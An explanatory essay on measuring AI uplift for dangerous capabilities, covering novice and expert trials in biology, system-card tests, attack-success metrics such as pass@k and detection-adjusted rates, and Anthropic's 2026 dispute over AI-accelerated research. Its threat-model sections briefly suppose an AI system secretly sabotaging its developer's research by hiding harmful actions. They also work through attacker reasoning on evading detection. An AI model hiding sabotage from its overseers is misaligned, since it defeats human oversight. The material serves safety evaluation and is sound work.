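The people in METR's trials already knew how to do the work without AI. Safety evaluators also need to know how much a model helps someone who lacks the training, and whether it could do the work of a specialist a hostile group has failed to recruit. They test these two questions separately.

In a *novice trial*, evaluators recruit people with little experience of the subject and randomly assign half to use a model as well as the internet and half to use only the internet. Both groups get the same task, hours, equipment and number of retries. Scorers who do not know which group a result came from check it against a standard set beforehand. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

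An *expert trial* follows the same steps with trained people, such as biologists with doctorates. It needs a second group of similar experts who work without the model. Otherwise it shows only what the experts and the model can do together.

*Expert red-teaming* usually has no comparison group. To find the limit of what the model can do, specialists steer it towards the best result they can get, rewording prompts and rejecting bad answers as they go, and then rate how much it helped. Human-bounding elicitation depends on testers like these.

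| Design | Comparison | What evaluators hold equal | Who the participants represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice trial | Novices with only the internet | Task, hours, equipment, retries, prompting advice | An amateur with no expert to ask |
| Expert trial | Similar experts without the model | Task, hours, level of training, scoring | A trained scientist or small team |
| Expert red-teaming | A rating scale | The questions and the scale | A well-funded team that includes specialists |

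If only the participants with access to the model receive prompting advice, the result combines the effect of the model with the effect of the advice. If nobody receives advice, the trial represents people who start using a chatbot with no practice.

Developers' safety policies refer to both novices and experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has one threshold for helping people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, and another for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Trials with novices are better evidence about the first threshold, and trials with experts are better evidence about the second.

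### The Active Site laboratory trial

The largest public novice trial in a physical laboratory took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

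Everyone first took the same four-hour course on using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the filters that block dangerous requests were switched off.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could not study at home. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, so the outcome resembles pass@k for a person and a model together, with k limited by the time available. The main analysis kept all 153 people, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions.

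The table combines the main result with the rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | With a model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Using pipettes accurately | 82% | 78% |
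| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four in the model group and five in the internet group. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6, so the main result is compatible with the model hindering people, making no difference or helping them a lot.

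The researchers had planned for far more successes than the trial produced. They assumed success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence against a very large average effect in mid-2025, but not against a modest one.

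People with a model were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who never starts a task counts as missing every step in it. If having a model led a few more people to start, that group would be ahead at many steps at once.

Judging by the records, many participants also did not get the most out of the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day. However, 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with a model came to think it less helpful, while people without one increasingly believed it would have helped them.

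Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting skill than they had. This comparison can't establish how much using a model helps, though, because people who are stuck probably ask more questions.

### How recoding the failures changed the reading

Many people took the result as evidence that *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and cannot easily get from text, was a barrier. The DNA assembly task seemed to fit this explanation. Of the 77 people with a model, 60 requested materials for the task and 56 of those requested the right ones, but only 12 completed it. It looked as though the models had given good advice and the participants had failed at the lab work.

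*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND that undermines this reading. The original coding counted a request as correct if it included the right materials, even when the person had also asked for several wrong ones. The reanalysis used laboratory notebooks to identify the materials and method each person used in their last attempt.

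By that standard, 33 people had chosen the right materials, and 29 of them had also chosen a suitable method. The next table shows how this standard changes where the 77 people are recorded as having stopped.

| Outcome | Original coding | Coding by final attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Had an unworkable plan | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed at the bench | 44 | 17 |
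| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The overall success rate is still 16%, but most of the failures that seemed to come from poor hands-on skill now seem to come from bad plans. Success at the hands-on step rises from 12 out of 56 (21%) to 12 out of 29 (41%). If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task.

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper bound, because people with bad plans might also have failed at the bench if their plans had been good. The 29 may have been the more able participants. Coding by the final attempt could also push the figure up. Someone might have a workable plan in week five, make a mistake at the bench, blame the plan and switch to a worse one. She would count as a planning failure, even though her first failure was at the bench. Successes can't be reclassified this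 way, because everyone who succeeded had a workable plan at the end.

The 41% is also the share of people who succeeded with unlimited attempts, so the chance of success in a single attempt could be much lower. With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 61%.

The counts describe the model group, so without a comparison they can't show whether the models made planning better or worse than an internet search would have. Under the original coding, Hong and colleagues found that people with a model made their first request sooner than the internet group but were about as likely to request the right materials.

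The reanalysis also found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models were much less robust to poor prompts. The result of any novice trial therefore depends partly on how well the model handles poor prompts, and a newer model could help the same people more even if they received no further training. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Even with better advice, novices would still face failures in the lab work itself, and only a new trial can show how many would overcome them.

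SecureBio scientists had already warned against relying on those failures. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site results give this some support, since 55% of novices with only the internet learned to grow cells. But only 12% of that group produced the harmless virus, so basic skills were not enough for most people to complete the harder work.

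### When the model knows the answer and the user does not

Novices have gained more from models on written tasks. CSIS cites a British finding that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have. A study by Scale Labs, SecureBio and university researchers found that novices with a model beat trained experts on several biology benchmarks and consistently did better than novices limited to internet search.

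These results show how much a model helps people produce a good answer on paper, and even on such tasks novices do not always benefit. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 British adults and asked them to respond to medical scenarios as if they were facing them at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five responses, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

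Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The fourth group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

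The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time in conversation with participants. When the models failed to mention one, it was often because participants had left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user supplied more in only seven of those.

Participants then failed to pick out the correct suggestions, much like someone with a hundred proofs and no way to tell which is right. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so they chose little better than chance.

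In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, says that the AI has the knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". That fits the results for naming conditions, but it fits less well for deciding what to do, where the models alone were right only 56% of the time. People with a model chose correctly at most 44% of the time, about the same as people without one.

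All three models date from 2024, so the trial is poor evidence about what people could achieve with current ones. A newer model might ask about the missing symptoms or explain more clearly which condition is most likely. The more lasting lesson comes from a test in which Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted how real people would do in each scenario.

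### Expert-assisted tests in system cards

Anthropic describes several tests with experts in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes on its models' abilities and risks. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training, but no experience of weapons or defence work, each had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the literature. Graders used a 96-point scale that included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

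| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

Six more biologists worked with only the internet and did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at an average below 1.8 critical failures.

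The last two rows show that biologists with Mythos Preview did no better, on average, than the model alone. This casts some doubt on the assumption that experts raise a model's performance, but five attempts are too few to settle the question. Because the trial compares biologists with and without a model and also reports the model's result alone, readers can begin to see what the biologists and the model each contributed.

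In the red-teaming described in the same card, more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and immunologists, rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

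Anthropic measured uplift against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. That comparison may be right for judging the total effect of AI, but it doesn't show what the new model adds for someone who already uses last year's model.

The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 puts more emphasis on skill with models. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one.

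Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge, and called it the strongest evidence from any single test that the model could replace scarce expertise. But generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, and only slightly less often if it made a small difference.

The exercise does not measure uplift directly because every pair had access to the model. The graders estimated that similar plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but this figure depends on their judgment.

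The same card describes a chemistry trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. External experts graded the results. Another test used five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. All five teams produced plans with critical gaps.

### The dispute over which result to believe

Novice trials may understate the risk. METR (2026), in lessons written by one of the Active Site trial's authors, points out that such a trial measures users' skill as well as the model's ability. Many participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and outsiders may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The model group got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days, and the trial's paper appeared six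 months later.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. An average over volunteers is weak evidence about the most capable or determined person who might misuse a model, and a threat model may depend on that person. The researchers found no group of participants who benefited much more than others, but they tested for this on only one task and could easily have missed a small group.

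There are also reasons to think an amateur would do worse outside the trial. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, paid participants for their time and let them practise the steps as separate tasks. Someone acting alone would have to arrange all this and then join the steps together. That would lower success rates both with and without a model, and nobody yet knows how it would affect the difference between them. METR leaves open whether such trials overstate or understate real effects.

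Expert tests have the opposite weakness, because the expert may supply skill that an amateur lacks. In the Mythos 5 tests, specialists repeatedly made the model revise or withdraw over-optimistic plans and had to use their own knowledge to separate promising ideas from speculation. Anthropic writes that getting the best scientific work from its models still takes scientific knowledge, skill with language models and often several rounds of revision. It says the model's capabilities "rapidly diminished" when the steering was poor.

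The Mythos Preview card allows a rough comparison between specialists and non-specialist biologists using the same model. The specialists could consistently construct catastrophic scenarios that they judged largely feasible. The ten non-specialists had up to 16 hours for a similar exercise, and none produced a plan free of critical shortcomings. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since the specialists rated their own scenarios while outside experts graded the non-specialists' plans.

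Experts' impressions of uplift can also mislead. Several red-teamers thought the model helped most in areas where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may fail to notice its mistakes outside their own field.

The specialists' help, like the engineer's hint, is a realistic part of the test if the threat model is a state programme, but not if it is an amateur.

### Separating the person's skill from the model's

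Evaluators can separate these effects by varying one kind of skill at a time. Suppose a larger trial produced these invented success rates:

| Participants | Internet only | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 10% |
| Novices with 40 hours of prompting practice | 5% | 25% |
| Experts | 60% | 70% |

Reporting only the 70% would make the model look very dangerous, although similar experts reached 60% without it. The first row alone would put the uplift at five percentage points and miss the 20-point uplift for people who had practised. Practice made no difference to people without a model, so it taught people how to use a model rather than how to do the biology.

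Active Site gave both groups the same four-hour course. That made the comparison fair, but the trial cannot show what the course achieved or whether a longer one would have helped. Testing this would require four groups instead of two, and each would have to be twice as large to measure the difference between two uplifts as precisely as a single uplift. A trial like Active Site's would then need about 600 participants instead of 150.

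Pairing each novice with a skilled model user would also remove poor prompting. The helper must know little about the subject, or the trial will have the same problem as an expert test. Anthropic's teams included skilled model users, but measuring what they added would require a comparison with similar teams that had none.

The most useful addition to an expert test is a matched group that works without the model. The chemistry trial had one, but it included only three people, so a single unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. Running the model alone on the same task, as Anthropic did in the protocol trial, helps show whether the experts improved its work. If the task involves a laboratory, evaluators can run the model alone only on the written part.

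Trials need to be repeated because the models they test become outdated. METR proposes running them about twice a year, or even continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but most of the cost was fixed, and METR expects later trials to be quicker to set up. Randomly assigning people to an old or a new model during the same weeks, as METR did in its fixed-task pilot, would help. Otherwise, some of the apparent progress could come from the public's growing experience with chatbots.

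A cheaper option is to give a newer model the questions that novices asked in an old trial and check its advice. This keeps the poor prompts the same and changes only the model. It works best for the first question in a conversation, because a better answer would have led the novice to ask something different next. Evaluators could use another model to play the novice for the rest of the conversation, but the Oxford results give little reason to trust a simulated novice.

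## How the choice of measure changes a risk-threshold decision

Developers have to use results like these to decide on safeguards, usually by comparing the results with a capability threshold. Current rules describe fairly well who might misuse a model, but they tend to let evaluators choose the number of attempts and hours.

### What the rules specify

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's two weapons thresholds in more detail. The first concerns a model that helps people with basic training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The second concerns a model that could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists on a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates. Neither threshold specifies how many attempts these people get, how long they work or what success rate counts as significant help. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet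 give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) still listed this July version as current on December 2.

A model can cross one threshold without crossing the other. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the first but not the second, and described that judgment as uncertain.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties elicitation to the threat model, so testers' resources should reflect those of the people who might misuse the AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability. It also notes that the framework gives no details of the capability evaluations. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious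 risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could become dangerous without further safeguards. The April update added a second, "tracked" set of levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

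Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers may follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use.

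Those two requirements can conflict, because state-of-the-art elicitation may take skills that an amateur lacks. The institute's examples of what evaluators might adjust include computing power, tools and further training, but not the number of attempts. One developer in its comparison reports pass@5 for some weapons-related tests. Another could choose pass@1 or pass@50 and get a very different result.

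### Reading a capability level off a curve

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes a way to turn many test results into one number. The evaluator runs each task several times, groups the tasks by difficulty and plots the success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a preset value, such as 10%.

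Suppose a model gets these invented results, and every task at a given level has the same success rate:

| Difficulty level | Success rate per attempt | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 70% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 97% |
| 4 | 12% | 72% |
| 5 | 2% | 18% |

If the points are joined with straight lines, the success rate per attempt crosses 10% at a difficulty of 4.2, so the model's level is 4.2. If the evaluator had set the preset rate at 50%, the level would be 2.5. If she had kept the 10% rate but plotted pass@10, the model would score above 10% at every difficulty, and its level would be above the top of the scale.

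A preset success-rate threshold depends on an unstated assumption about retries. Someone who succeeds on 10% of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in six or seven attempts. A 10% threshold is appropriate for an attacker who can try that often, but it is too strict for one who can try only once and too lenient for one who can try a thousand times.

Irregular then compares the capability levels with a threat model. Most attacks can succeed by several routes, each requiring its own combination of skills, and a model poses the risk if it has all the skills for any one route. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails could not attack a large company's network by itself. The risk rises sharply if it can also exploit flaws and move between computers, even at a basic level.

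When an attack combines several skills, the number of attempts it takes depends on where the attacker must restart after a failure. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 10% success rate. If the attacker can retry each step separately, the attack takes 30 attempts at individual steps on average. If every failure sends the attacker back to the first step, it takes 1,110. A capability level for each skill does not distinguish these cases.

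### One invented model, several verdicts

Suppose a model's task is to break into a test network. It succeeds on 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $20. If an expert spends three hours steering an attempt, the success rate rises to 60%. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at a success rate of 50%.

| Measure | Result | At least 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5% | No |
| pass@10 | 40% | No |
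| pass@100 | 99% | Yes |
| pass^10 | About one in ten trillion | No |
| One attempt with three hours of expert steering | 60% | Yes |
| Expected cost per success | $400 | Depends on the attacker's budget |

The model crosses the threshold at the fourteenth attempt, when the attacker has spent $280. It would therefore pass under a policy that assumed a $200 budget and fail under one that assumed $300. Few developers' policies are precise enough to determine which result applies.

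Anyone who has $400 and can recognise a successful break-in can expect the model to complete the task, yet its time horizon makes it look harmless. If the task takes a skilled person eight hours and is typical for tasks of that length, a 5% success rate implies a 50% time horizon of only 25 minutes, with β set to 1 in METR's formula.

Expert help can cost less than repeated unaided attempts. If the expert charges $60 an hour, a steered attempt costs $200 and each success costs $333 on average, compared with $400 per success for unaided attempts. Above about $73 an hour, unaided retries would be cheaper, assuming that software can check the results.

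The 60% is the success rate of the expert and the model together, not the model's uplift. If the same expert could break in 45% of the time without the model, the model adds 15 percentage points, so it would fall below a 50% threshold set on uplift. An amateur who could not supply the expert's hints would again have a 5% chance of success per attempt.

All these verdicts also depend on the evaluator knowing the success rate. If she saw one success in 20 attempts, her estimate would be 5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 25%. The chance of success within 14 attempts could therefore be from 2% to 98%, so she would need many more attempts before reaching a verdict.

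### When a failure can end the campaign

So far, a failed attempt has cost $20 and had no other consequence. Now suppose that each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out permanently.

Let d be the chance that a failure leads to detection, and let S be the attacker's chance of ever succeeding. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails unnoticed and the attacker is back at the start. So:

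S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + d(1 − p))

With p at 5% and d at 20%, S is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%. The same model has a pass@100 of 99%, but most attackers would never reach the hundredth attempt. The average campaign lasts just over four attempts. The first ten attempts give a 19.5% chance of success, and later ones add just over one percentage point.

This change does not affect the expected cost per success. Each attempt still costs $20 and succeeds 5% of the time, so each success still costs $400 on average. But the defenders now detect and end nearly four campaigns for every one that succeeds.

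Detection also reverses the comparison between retries and expert help. Without detection, an attacker who retries unaided often enough is almost certain to succeed, compared with a 60% chance for a single steered attempt. With detection, unlimited unaided attempts have a 21% chance of success, while repeated steered attempts have an 88% chance. An evaluator who tested only unaided attempts would underestimate what a skilled attacker could do against a well-defended network.

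This model would reach the 50% threshold only if each failure had less than about a 5.3% chance of detection. That chance is hard to measure, and it may change during an attack. Defenders may become more alert after a suspicious failure, or the attacker may learn to hide better.

Attackers may also avoid the problem by practising on a copy of the target. If they can reproduce the network's software, the model can make a hundred attempts in private, and the attackers can then use a method that worked against the real target. In that case pass@100 is the better guide, if the copy is accurate.

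Attackers can also try several companies. If detection by one company doesn't warn the others, an attacker who tries ten has about a 90% chance of breaking into at least one. The 21% chance applies only when the attacker wants to break into a particular company.

### Matching the measure to the threat model

Pass@k and expected cost per success measure the danger well when the attacker can make repeated attempts, can recognise a success and loses little by failing. If a failure may expose the attacker, the evaluator should instead measure the success rate within a few attempts and adjust it for the chance of detection.

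Physical work needs a different kind of test because a failed experiment may use up a week and some scarce materials, and the person may not understand what went wrong. Running the model a thousand times can produce a better plan on paper, but only a trial with people, like Active Site's, can show whether a novice could carry it out.

Pass^k suits cases in which every attempt must succeed. Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that might secretly sabotage the company's own research, and such sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to succeed. If a model has a 95% chance of hiding each harmful action, it has only a 36% chance of hiding all of 20 independent actions.

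| Threat model | What a failure costs | Measure that fits | What the threshold should specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals attacking many poorly defended websites | A few dollars | pass@k and expected cost per success | The attackers' budget |
| A state group with one well-guarded target | Possible detection | Success within a few attempts, adjusted for detection | The chance of detection and whether the group can rehearse |
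| An amateur making a known pathogen | Weeks of work and materials | Novice trial with laboratory work | Training, hours and equipment |
| A funded team that lacks a specialist | Months of skilled work | Expert trial with a matched group | The team's skills and existing tools |
| An AI system secretly sabotaging its developer | Exposure | pass^k | The number of actions it must hide |
| AI speeding up AI research | Computing power and staff time | Rate of progress compared with a period without AI help | The baseline period and the increase that matters |

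Some threat models need two measures. A state group that rehearses on a copy of a network before attacking the real one can retry with little consequence during the rehearsal, but not during the attack. The evaluator could use pass@k for the rehearsal, then measure how often the resulting method works on the first attempt against a slightly different network.

### How much effort to assume

The argument for assuming that attackers will put in a lot of effort is that missing a dangerous model can do far more harm than restricting a harmless one. Elicitation also keeps improving, so evaluators who only match what attackers do today may underestimate what attackers could get from the same model a year later.

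OpenAI made a cautious decision of this kind in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Under such a standard, a developer acts unless it has good evidence that the model falls short of the threshold, even if no test has proved the danger.

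A risk threshold becomes useless if it allows too much effort. If the threshold is a 50% chance of at least one success within 1,000 attempts, any model that succeeds on more than about 0.07% of attempts crosses it. A model that succeeds once in 1,400 attempts and a model that succeeds on half of its attempts would both cross it. Once every new model crosses, the developer can no longer use the threshold to decide which models need more protection.

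False alarms have downsides too. Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Mythos 5.1 that the safeguards on the general-release version will block some harmless requests. A biologist or security researcher may lose help that could have prevented harm.

A developer can be cautious without assuming unrealistic attackers. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model costs (1 − q)F on average, and releasing it without restrictions costs qM. The developer should therefore restrict it when:

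q > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5%. The evaluator can then estimate what realistic attackers would achieve, and the developer can still act on a small chance that the estimate is too low. Setting the threshold this way is clearer than adding more attempts to the test, because outsiders can see and dispute how much weight it gives to safety.

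The main weakness of this approach is that evaluators often know little about the attackers. They can address this by testing a range of budgets. An attacker using the invented model needs only $280 for an even chance of success, so the model is a concern under almost any realistic assumption. With a model that succeeds on 0.07% of attempts, the attacker would need about $20,000 for the same chance. A criminal gang could afford that, but most people acting alone probably couldn't, so the decision depends on the threat model.

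### The dispute over AI progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was disputed in 2026, and both the choice of measure and the standard of proof affected the verdict. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the cause and the trend seems likely to speed up progress further. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to this threshold since the previous report.

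Tests on fixed tasks soon became uninformative. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on its ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was less confident in its own assessment because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate".

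For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR supplemented this with its own tests, which it ran during ten business days of access.

Measures of staff productivity pointed to a large effect but were hard to interpret. METR (2026) had concluded in May that an Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*,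 Redwood Research had doubted that an earlier model made staff as productive as they would be if they worked four times as fast.

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, so even a reliable figure for researchers' productivity would not show whether the company had crossed it. The policy gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, the efficiency of algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

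Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar argument and adds a simple model of research. She assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments contribute equally, so labour has to speed up by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. Tripling algorithmic progress would then take researchers working nine times as fast. If u is the speed-up in their work, and algorithms and computing power start with equal shares of progress:

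rate of AI progress = (1 + √u) / 2

| Speed-up in researchers' work | Rate of AI progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 1.9 times |
| 9 times | 2 times |

Under these assumptions, AI would reach a threshold set at doubled researcher productivity long before one set at doubled progress. Cotra thinks the speed-up needed today may be about ten times, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times. Both figures are very uncertain, so their agreement is not strong evidence.

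METR then measured progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using staff interviews and what Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe as about 11 weeks of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and the estimate from Anthropic's own capability index as about 1.9 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

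This kind of measure avoids having to choose a number of attempts or a level of steering, because Anthropic's progress already reflects every retry and hint its staff used and every output they rejected. But it also reflects hiring, computing power and better management, so METR had to judge how much of the progress was due to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

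The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. If AI had already sped up progress by 10% during METR's baseline period, a measured doubling would be 2.2 times the rate without AI.

The estimated speed-up was so close to two that the verdict on whether the models had crossed the threshold depended on the standard of proof. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the private version gave a central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that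 they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then made two announcements in November that seemed contradictory but could both be true. On November 9, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the company did not think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this second statement was based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress.

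| Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's central estimate in August | Not crossed |
| Whether the July models had plausibly crossed | Crossed |
| What Anthropic observed in Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed |
| What Anthropic expected from future models in November | Crossed |

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

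The dispute supports using a realistic measure with a cautious decision rule. The effort Anthropic was already making gave METR enough cause for concern, without assuming unlimited effort. But waiting for a central estimate above two would have made the decision depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2, when the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3. Crossing the threshold means, among other things, that an outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted risk report. An unnecessary review would do far less harm than missing a real doubling, so Anthropic had good reason to apply at least that requirement in August, when it already considered a doubling plausible.
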